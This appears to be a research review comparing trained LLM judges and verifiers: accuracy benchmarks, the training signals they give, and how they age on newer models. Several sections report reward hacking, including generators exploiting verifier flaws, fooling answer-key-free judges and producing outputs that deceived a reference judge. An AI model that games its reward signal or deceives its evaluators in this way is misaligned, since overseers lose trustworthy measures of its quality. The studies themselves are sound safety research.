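| Check | Critique that finds B's error | Critique that calls B's answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Decision support | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each of about 12,000 comparisons, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They ranked the judgments with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones, and ordered each group by critique score. They used the top judgments as about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, then ran DPO on about 8,000 pairs of a high-ranked and a low-ranked judgment. In about 3,000 of those pairs, both verdicts are correct and only the quality of the critique differs, so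 a filter that checks only verdicts couldn't have produced them.

A Llama-3.1-8B judge trained with DeCert scored 67.0% on RM-Bench and 42.6% on JudgeBench, compared with 63.3% and 39.1% when trained on the same data using verdicts alone. A Qwen3-8B judge scored 76.2% and 52.0% with DeCert, compared with 73.5% and 48.3% using verdicts alone. The JudgeBench gains are only 12 or 13 pairs each, but DeCert scored higher in all four comparisons.

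The critiques improved more clearly. Conclusions that didn't follow from the stated reasons fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, and claims without evidence that a response was more correct fell from 35.0% to 25.1%. The critiques also came closer to human explanations, which DeCert never uses in training.

Sounder critiques haven't yet made these judges the most accurate of their size. J1-8B, which started from the same Llama model and was trained only on verdicts, scores 73.4% on RM-Bench, 6.4 points above the DeCert version. The two score about the same on JudgeBench. FARE-8B, without writing a critique, beats DeCert's Qwen version on JudgeBench by eight points.

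DeCert's coverage check is also weak. On 500 examples with human annotations, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the important issues people listed, and the more expensive GPT-4o did no better. A critique can therefore get a perfect coverage score while missing most of what a person would mention. In a test with planted flaws, the overall score dropped noticeably for about 90% of critiques with invented evidence, but for only 67% of those with key points removed.

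A critique may be sound without being the real basis for the verdict, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Their closest test of this was to edit one response so that an important issue changed, then check whether the critique's assessment of that issue also changed. For the Llama judge, the share of critiques whose assessment changed rose from 64.5% to 88.9%. This shows that the critiques depend more on what the responses contain, but a model could still write such a critique to justify a verdict it would have given anyway.

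## Does a more accurate evaluator give a better training signal?

A more accurate evaluator often gives a better training signal, but not always. Evaluators with much higher accuracy usually train better generators, or at least harm them less. In several experiments where the difference in accuracy was smaller, the evaluator with the higher test score trained the worse generator.

### What a fixed test leaves out

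The answers in a fixed test set come from models that were not trained to satisfy the evaluator being tested. In reinforcement learning, each update makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, including those rewarded by mistake. Suppose a verifier accepts any wrong answer that contains an odd phrase, and one test answer in a thousand contains it. The flaw lowers the verifier's test accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a generator trained on its verdicts could learn to use the phrase in every answer. The verifier would then accept all of them, and the reward would rise without the improvement it was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

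Some mistakes also do more harm than others. In online DPO, the generator writes two new outputs for each prompt and learns to prefer the one the evaluator picked. Raychev and colleagues show that a wrong pick changes the gradient for that pair by β∇Δ, where Δ is the generator's log-probability margin in favour of the better output, measured relative to a frozen copy of the generator. The size and direction of ∇Δ differ between pairs, so two evaluators with the same error rate can train the generator differently. The evaluator also affects which pairs are used for training, because it judges each pair in both orders and the training program drops the pair if the two verdicts cancel out.

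### Picking the best of ten answers

Reranking avoids most of this, because the generator doesn't learn from the verdicts. Xu and colleagues gave FARE a ready-made set of ten answers to each question. FARE compared the answers in pairs, without writing critiques, and the researchers scored the ones it picked. These are the results for answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The best possible pick is correct whenever at least one of the ten answers is correct.

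| Questions | No reranking | Picked by FARE-8B | Picked by FARE-20B | Best possible pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 24.7 | 35.7 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| CHAMP (maths) | 29.3 | 34.1 | 44.1 | 60.0 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 54.5 | 59.8 | 68.8 | 76.5 |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 31.7 | 34.8 | 41.8 | 56.8 |

FARE-20B achieves 91% of the possible improvement on MATH and 40% on BigCodeBench. The MATH result probably overstates how good the evaluator is. FARE's training data includes questions from the MATH dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B was one of the 12 models that wrote answers for that data, so FARE-20B had trained on similar questions and mistakes.

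A comparison with gpt-oss-20B, FARE-20B's starting model, supports this. When both write critiques, FARE-20B's picks score 13.7 points higher on MATH, averaged over four generators, but only 2.4 points higher on the other five sets of questions. The MATH gain is in line with FARE-20B's 10.5-point gain on ProcessBench, which also tests maths, but its much smaller gains on JudgeBench and RM-Bench did little to predict it.

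FARE-20B improved on the unranked answer in all 24 combinations of generator and question set. FARE-8B made the result worse in five of them, all with generators of at least 32 billion parameters. On CHAMP, for example, it lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score from 75.2 to 70.0.

Choosing from more answers can help further. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose judges apply written criteria to medical and scientific answers. When the judges had four answers to choose from, the ones they chose scored 7.8 points higher on average than a single answer. With 40 to choose from, the gain was 17.2 points, so even at that number the judges' mistakes did not outweigh the benefit of a wider choice.

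Judging unfinished answers was less dependable. In beam search, the judge scores partial answers and the generator continues only the highest-scoring ones. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 40.5 and 54.8 on science questions, below the 55.1 it scored by writing a single answer.

### FARE as a verifier during training

Xu and colleagues also used FARE to train a generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, with GRPO. The questions came from WebInstruct-Verified, which covers maths, science and other subjects. FARE compared each answer with a reference answer. An accepted answer scored 1 point, minus up to 0.5 if its length differed from the reference's, and an answer the program couldn't read scored −0.5.

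With FARE-20B as the verifier, the generator's average over six benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 45.2. A cruder verifier would have produced much of that rise. Compared with string matching, the final score was 14.1% higher in relative terms with FARE-20B and 8.8% higher with FARE-8B. If these percentages refer to the same six-benchmark average, string matching reached about 39.6 and FARE-20B added about 5.6 points. The final score with FARE-20B was also 9.4% higher, again in relative terms, than with General-Verifier, a model trained on verification data from the same distribution as the questions.

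In this experiment, higher accuracy went with a better training signal. On the hard part of VerifyBench, a rule-based checker called Math-Verify scores 32.5%, FARE-8B 78.4% and FARE-20B 85.1%. But the run lasted only 120 steps, compared with 700 for the model whose training set-up Xu and colleagues borrowed. The generator therefore had little time to drift towards answers that FARE wrongly accepts.

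### A better verifier that trained a worse generator

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a case where fine-tuning made a verifier more accurate but less useful. They began with hand-written rules for matching maths answers. The rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 14% of correct ones on average, and that share rises as generators get stronger. The researchers therefore added a small model to recheck the answers the rules had rejected.

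They tried DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as released and a version they had fine-tuned for verification by rejection sampling. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. Both are measured only on answers the rules had rejected. The last column shows how a Qwen2.5-7B generator trained with each verifier scored on average across six maths benchmarks.

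| Second opinion | Precision | Recall | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| Released model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on both measures, yet using it removed most of the benefit. Huang and colleagues compared its rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts and found that the generator had learned to exploit the verifier. The 55.6 comes from the run's best checkpoint.

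They then tested verifiers on answers built to fool them. All the verifiers that write out their reasoning were easily fooled, whether or not they had been fine-tuned for the task. Verifiers that give only a verdict were notably harder to fool, and a training run with one of these showed no reward hacking. Evaluators like FARE may share the weakness because they also learn by rejection sampling, though FARE's data is far more varied and many of its training judgments have no critique.

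### When the judge has no answer key

A judge without a reference answer is easier to fool because it has only the solution itself to go on. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 generators on grade-school maths problems using a range of such judges. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution in which every step is right except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

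The table covers the 0.5-billion-parameter generator, which solved 33% of held-out problems at the start. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The "fooled" column shows how far the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers moved, on a scale where 0% is its initial rate and 100% means it accepts all of them.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Fooled | Generator's accuracy after 150 steps |
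|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 98% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 99% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 83% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 85% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 67% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 37% | 33% |

More accurate judges tended to have a lower fooled share, with a fairly strong rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and the fooled share over all 12 combinations of judge and generator. Accuracy doesn't explain all of the variation, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B have almost the same AUC, but training fooled one of them noticeably more than the other.

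Even the best judge only avoided lowering accuracy, and no combination raised average held-out accuracy by more than four points at any stage. The larger generator, with 1.5 billion parameters, had room to improve, since a reward from the answer key raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller generator showed no clear gain within 150 steps even with the answer key, so for that generator the declines in the table are better evidence about the judges than the lack of gains.

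### Story judges: the less accurate ones train better writers

Raychev and colleagues also used their judges to train story writers. The judges trained with GRPO reasoned before giving a verdict, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning gave only a verdict. On a fixed set of stories, the GRPO judges had agreed with the reference evaluator more often than the fine-tuned judges of the same size.

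The researchers trained the generators with online DPO and had the reference evaluator compare their stories. They converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The table shows how many Elo points the best stage of each run with a verdict-only judge was ahead of the best stage with a reasoning judge.

| Generator | Judge | Lead of the verdict-only judge's generator | 95% interval |
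|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The verdict-only judges do better in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval is above zero. The intervals account only for the limited number of comparisons between stories, so a second training run could shift the results further.

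The generators trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their best stage, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. One run with a 4-billion-parameter generator and judge clearly shows reward hacking. Between steps 320 and 460, the generator's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference evaluator fell from 803 to 501.

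Another experiment avoids the difference in format by comparing seven checkpoints of the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. However, the generator trained with the 250-step checkpoint was better than the one trained with the 300-step checkpoint. More judge training therefore helped the generator only up to a point, even though the judge's accuracy kept improving. The exact turning point is uncertain because each checkpoint was used to train only one generator.

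Judge size was a better guide to training results than judge accuracy. With a 4-billion-parameter generator, the best rating was 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter one and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. For reasoning judges, however, going from 8 to 14 billion parameters made the result slightly worse.

All these ratings depend on one learned reference evaluator, which is itself a verdict-only Qwen3 model. Raychev and colleagues checked two of the settings with a different judge, Qwen3-235B. The generators trained with verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, interval 42% to 63%). They won 25 of 40 when the judges had 14 billion parameters, but only 17 of 40 when the judges had 4 billion. The check doesn't confirm a real advantage, but it is too small to rule one out. The training may also have made the stories repetitive.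 In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter generator and judge, 94% of the stories from the generator trained with the verdict-only judge began with the same line.

### The Meta and Yale study: reasoning judges come out ahead

Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with general instructions. They used each of their scoring judges to train three generators of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, then rated the results.

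Every generator trained with a judge that doesn't reason ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score from their own judge while the reference judge's ratings fell. With larger judges, the reference judge's ratings peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. A KL penalty for drifting from the original generator didn't prevent it either.

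When reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, distilled from the reference judge and then trained with GRPO, supplied the training signal, the reference judge's ratings of the trained model's outputs rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues found, however, that the gains came from outputs that deceived the reference judge, and also GPT-4.1 when it judged them on another benchmark. The reasoning judges therefore did not prevent reward hacking, which the reference judge also failed to detect.

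An evaluator's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of responses, again measured with Krippendorff's alpha, did not predict which generators that judge would rate highly.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's view of the generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria from the reference judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
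| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled then GRPO | 85.9 | High ratings |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled then GRPO | 89.3 | High ratings |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking that the reference judge could detect, while a 4-billion-parameter judge with almost four points lower agreement did not. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but only one led to detectable reward hacking.

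The length of the reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues distilled 8-billion-parameter judges from reasoning of different lengths. The judge that averaged 43 tokens led to more severe hacking than the one that averaged 200, and neither matched the results of the one that averaged about 980.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Raychev and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
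|---|---|---|
| Task | Short stories | General instructions |
| Training of the reasoning judges | GRPO alone | Distillation of the reference judge's reasoning, then GRPO |
| What the judge does | Compares pairs | Scores single responses, with a smaller test on pairs |
| Training of the generator | Online DPO | GRPO |
| Reference judge | Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned, verdict only | gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning |
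| Judges whose generators it rated higher | Verdict only | Distilled reasoning |

Whether the judge scores single responses or compares pairs probably isn't the cause. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with judges that compare pairs, and the distilled reasoning judge again did better. They kept this test small because comparing every pair of responses in a group made training take about six times as long. The task may matter, since reasoning helps judges less on matters of taste, but neither study varied the task enough to tell.

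How the reasoning judges were trained explains much of the conflict. Raychev and colleagues' judges were not trained on reasoning from their reference evaluator, which produces none. The closest equivalents in the Meta and Yale study are the judges trained by GRPO alone, and these also led to reward hacking, so the two studies don't contradict each other about judges trained this way.

The choice of reference judge may explain the rest. In both studies, the reference judge gave its highest ratings to generators trained by the judges built most like it. These were the verdict-only judges when the reference was verdict-only, and the judges that had learned to imitate its reasoning when the reference was a reasoning judge. A judge that resembles the reference will tend to share its mistakes, so a generator can exploit those mistakes and still get high ratings from the reference. The ratings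 fall and reveal the hacking when the generator exploits a mistake that the reference doesn't share.

This is an inference from the pattern of results, and Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own reference evaluator without testing it. If the inference is right, neither study establishes which kind of judge trains the better generator, because each measured quality with a judge biased toward one side of the comparison. Human ratings would be the best way to settle this. A cheaper check would be to have each study's reference judge rate the other's generators.

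### Rewards that can't tell answers apart

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the rewards for a generator's outputs have low variance, however accurate the reward model is.

Suppose a generator writes three answers, A, B and C, from best to worst. One evaluator scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which puts all three pairs in the right order. Another scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, which reverses B and C. Basic reinforcement learning weights each answer by how far its score is from the average. For A, that distance is 0.01 with the first evaluator and 0.5 with the second, so the less accurate evaluator pushes the generator towards the best answer 50 times as hard.

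The variance depends on the generator as well as the evaluator, since an evaluator may give clearly different scores to one model's outputs but similar scores to another's. The paper therefore also concludes that an evaluator that works well for training one generator can work poorly for another, which a single benchmark ranking cannot show.

GRPO partly avoids the problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With either evaluator in the example, A's advantage would then be between 1.2 and 1.5. But GRPO still can't separate exact ties, and it magnifies tiny differences whether or not they are meaningful.

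Zhang and colleagues studied tied rewards by changing only the form of the verdict. Their judge checks a response against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The judge either answers "true" or "false" for each criterion or rates it from 0 to 10. With four equally weighted criteria, ratings allow 41 possible rewards but true-or-false verdicts allow only five, so a group of eight responses given true-or-false verdicts must contain ties. If six of the eight responses earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied.

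Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of generator, judge and subject. Generators trained with ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, they scored higher in seven of eight, even though ratings lowered its accuracy in all four of its settings. The finer gradations apparently made its signal better for training despite the lower accuracy.

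The evidence for this is modest. Ten wins out of 16 is close to what chance would give, and seven out of eight is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the comparisons use the same trained generators. Most of the gains are also small, such as a rise from 0.261 to 0.269 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. With the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, ratings won only three of eight comparisons.

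For two other changes to the prompt, the generators' results matched accuracy more closely. Judging all the criteria in one call saved computation but lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and the generators did better in only six of 16 comparisons. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the best generator in 12 of 16 comparisons and the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. But asking for a verdict with no critique should also avoid this problem, and it did less well, so part of the difference may come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

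Liu and colleagues got finer rewards from whole-number scores without changing the prompt. They averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. For example, if the judge assigns a probability of 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the reward is 7.4.

### A small probe as the judge

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judged responses with a probe, a simple linear classifier that uses a language model's internal activations instead of the text it generates. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, processes a question, a response and one criterion, and the probe turns its activations into a probability that the response meets the criterion. Only the probe needs training. For the reinforcement learning experiments, this took 500 responses labelled by GPT-4o, at a cost of about $2.43.

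Xie and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter generator on science questions, using either probes on one of four sizes of Qwen3 or an ordinary generative judge as the evaluator. GPT-4o graded the results. The accuracy column shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for criteria met and not met.

| Judge | Accuracy on fixed responses | Trained generator's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | – | 0.232 |
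| Probe, 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Generative judge, 8B | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter probe trained the best generator and used 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 hours for the generative judge. Total training time fell only from about 11 hours to 9, because judging runs in parallel and the rest of the training takes just as long with either one.

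The generator trained with the most accurate judge in the table performed worst. Xie and colleagues suggest that saturation is the likely cause, because the larger probes gave more of the generator's responses rewards close to the limit, which left GRPO less variation to learn from. If their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as the usual one does, the problem may be a noisy signal more than a weak one, since tiny differences between near-identical rewards would count as much as large ones.

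The probe also had an advantage over the generative judge unrelated to its form. It was trained on labels from GPT-4o, which also graded the final generators, while the generative judge had no such training. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained generator's responses to the untrained generator's in 72 of 100 cases. This confirms that training with the probe helped, but it doesn't show that the probe gave a better training signal than the generative judge.

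## How well do trained evaluators judge newer models and unfamiliar questions?

Trained evaluators lose a few points of accuracy on responses from stronger models and on questions they did not see in training, but they keep most of their improvement from training. Nearly all the evidence comes from one study, which did not train any judges with reinforcement learning.

### Three tests of shelf life

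*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts nine generators into two groups by how often they solved olympiad-style maths problems. The weaker group, which includes Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, solved 17% to 26% of them. The stronger group, which includes Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42% to 50%. The stronger models are mostly newer, so the two groups serve as proxies for older and newer generators.

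The team sampled 20 answers per question from each generator and paired right answers with wrong ones from the same model. They then trained judges from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on 70,000 samples from one group or the other. GPT-4o wrote the judgments, and the judges learned from them by supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or both at once. No judge was trained on answers from its own starting model.

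The table gives the range of results on maths, in points of consistent accuracy. Each test set has 2,500 pairs, so a single score has a standard error of about one point.

| Comparison | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on older responses: newer responses minus older ones | −4.1 to −0.9 | −5.5 to −1.6 | −6.2 to −3.2 |
| Newer responses: gain from training on newer instead of older responses | +0.3 to +2.0 | +4.3 to +7.0 | +4.0 to +7.6 |
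| Older responses: effect of training on newer instead of older responses | −3.3 to −1.6 | −2.3 to +0.7 | −2.9 to +2.1 |
| Unseen questions minus questions seen in training | −4.7 to +0.6 | −9.4 to −2.8 | −10.2 to −4.7 |

### Why newer responses are harder

All nine judges trained on older responses did worse on newer ones, by 3.6 points on average. Untrained models dropped almost as much, by an average of 3.5 points, so most of the decline may be because the newer responses are harder to judge. Singh and colleagues instead interpret the decline as a failure to generalize.

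The gain from retraining is better evidence that judges become outdated, because it comes from comparing two judges on the same pairs. Training on newer responses instead of older ones raised accuracy on newer responses in all nine cases, by 4.1 points on average. Eight of the nine retrained judges were also more accurate on newer responses than on older ones, whereas the untrained models were less accurate on the newer ones.

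A judge can become less accurate on newer models' answers because it learns whichever cues separate right from wrong in its training data. Suppose each pair has one right and one wrong answer, and 60% of the wrong answers from older models contain an obvious arithmetic error. A judge that spots these errors and otherwise guesses is right on 80% of pairs (60% plus half of the other 40%). If only 30% of the newer models' wrong answers contain such an error, the same judge is right on 65%. The standard for a correct answer is the same, but training only required the judge to learn part of it.

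The effect was smaller on MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, which cover 14 fields. Judges trained on older responses lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer ones, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. The older and newer responses all came from ordinary instruction-tuned models released between June 2024 and March 2025. A judge from that period could lose more on the output of a 2026 reasoning model, which differs much more from the responses it was trained on.

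Xu and colleagues cite this study as a reason for training FARE on answers from 12 different generators.

### Updating an old judge

Judges retrained on newer responses still judge older ones about as well as the old judges did. The new judges averaged 1.1 points below the old ones on older maths responses and 0.7 points above them on older MMLU-Pro responses. A developer can therefore usually retire an old judge, even for evaluating older models.

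Continual training, in which the old judge trains further on newer responses, takes less compute than training a new judge from scratch. Singh and colleagues tested it with DPO on maths. The table shows consistent accuracy on newer responses.

| Starting model | Trained on older responses | Older, then newer | Newer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
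| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

In these scores, from the paper's appendix, judges trained only on newer responses stayed about four points ahead of judges updated through continual training. The paper concludes that continual training nearly removes this advantage, but the near-zero values it cites for Ministral and Mistral are the updated judge's gains over the old one, so the extra training hardly helped. On older responses, the updated judges scored within two points of the old ones.

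The comparison puts continual training at a disadvantage because the updated judges made one pass over the newer responses, while the others made three. The updated judges also trained with β = 1, which holds a model closer to its starting point than the usual 0.1. But lowering β to 0.1 helped the Llama judge only a little and left the other two 1.7 and 3.0 points below where they had started.

### FARE-Code: adapting a broad evaluator

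Further training worked much better for FARE-Code, which Xu and colleagues made from FARE-20B to judge software tests. FARE-20B was already 11.7 points more accurate than gpt-oss-20B, and one round of rejection sampling on 15,000 pairs added another 10.5 points. The paper reports a total relative improvement of 65%, which implies that accuracy rose from about 34% for gpt-oss-20B to about 56% for FARE-Code.

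FARE still had a lot of room to improve after its broad training. The 15,000 pairs are only 0.6% the size of its main dataset, but training on them produced nearly half of the total gain. For a developer with one narrow task, a small set of examples from that task would probably help more than another million general ones.

FARE-Code gained more than the updated maths judges, probably because it was trained on a less familiar task, while they were trained further on a task they had already learned, with somewhat different answers to judge. FARE-Code also learned from its own judgments, whereas the maths judges learned from GPT-4o's.

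These two gains don't show that a broad evaluator learns a new task faster than an ordinary model. Testing that would require training gpt-oss-20B on the same 15,000 pairs. The SFR-Judge experiment made such a comparison, and the broadly trained judge finished about ten points ahead.

### Unseen questions

Singh and colleagues tested unfamiliar questions by comparing the trained judges' accuracy on new answers to training questions and to questions held out of training. Accuracy averaged 4.9 points lower on the held-out questions for maths and 2.8 points lower for MMLU-Pro. Difficulty doesn't explain the maths gap, because the untrained models scored almost the same on both sets of questions. A judge that has seen a question many times may remember the answer, which helps it judge any response to that question.

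Across the maths judges, the training methods hardly differ in how much of the improvement over the untrained model survives on held-out questions. The share is 85% for supervised fine-tuning, 80% for DPO and 83% for the two together. The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning generalizes best, and it did have the smallest losses, but the share kept is a fairer measure because those judges had also learned less. With Mistral-24B and older responses, supervised fine-tuning lost 4.7 points and finished at 47.5%, while DPO lost 8.0 and finished at 68.6%.

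These held-out questions come from the same collections as the training questions, so the test measures memory for particular questions. It gives little information about how well a judge trained on maths would grade answers about, say, contract law. A developer who grades every new model on the same fixed questions could still benefit from training the judge on them, as long as nobody reports the resulting accuracy as accuracy on new questions.

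### Does supervised training memorize while reinforcement learning generalizes?

The claim that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning comes from a 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one of its tasks, a card game, the model combines the values of four cards to make 24. When the researchers changed the values of the face cards after training, the model trained with reinforcement learning performed better than the one trained with supervised fine-tuning.

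If the claim held for judges, it would be a strong reason to prefer J1's method to FARE's. Two replies, from October 2025 and April 2026, attribute much of the difference to the data and the training conditions. The October reply, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that supervised models kept applying the old rules largely because every training example had used the same instructions. Models trained on varied instructions adapted well to new ones. FARE's training data has some of this variety, because its developers wrote a separate rubric for each source dataset.

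All three papers studied reasoning tasks, not judging. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains the same judge once on curated or rejection-sampled data and once with reinforcement learning, then compares how much worse each version does on unseen questions or responses from newer models.

The closest evidence comes from judges trained on narrow data and tested on other benchmarks, and some of it favors reinforcement learning. After training on the same 22,000 pairs, EvalPlanner-8B scored below its starting model on JudgeBench, while J1-8B scored well above it. In the J4R experiments, distillation lowered accuracy on JudgeBench and GRPO raised it. However, FARE-8B improved on JudgeBench after supervised fine-tuning on its own judgments, so supervised training can work on unfamiliar pairs. Reinforcement learning can also fail, since GRPO alone made a medical judge worse than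 it was before training.

Adding GRPO to the shelf-life study would test the claim directly. At the speeds of the three published runs compared earlier, one pass over 70,000 items would take roughly 80 to 600 A100 GPU-hours.

### A hard case: choosing between research proposals

The shelf-life tests use questions with an answer key, which research proposals don't have. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

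Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They estimated human accuracy by comparing these labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion.

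Fable 5 scored 60%, but with only 92 pairs the standard error is about 5 points, so its score is barely distinguishable from guessing. All the other models scored within two standard errors of chance, the lowest at about 41%. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but did not reliably help the others.

Some errors arose because the models often judged how well a proposal answered its motivating question, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' justifications relied on that question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, the model got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right.

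A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed and suggested a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The discussion matters a good deal, because the researchers' initial preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time.

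Such low agreement would also be a problem for training an evaluator on this task. Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning both depend on correct labels, and another expert would confirm these labels 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion and filtering for confidence raised agreement to 68% but meant discarding most of the judgments. Giving the models examples of the researchers' preferences had mixed results. Some models used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked, and training on a small set of labels could teach the same shortcut.

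Larger tests are becoming available. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench to test whether models can spot unsound methods before anyone runs the experiments. It uses 1,099 real research proposals, with labels based on reviewers' assessments.
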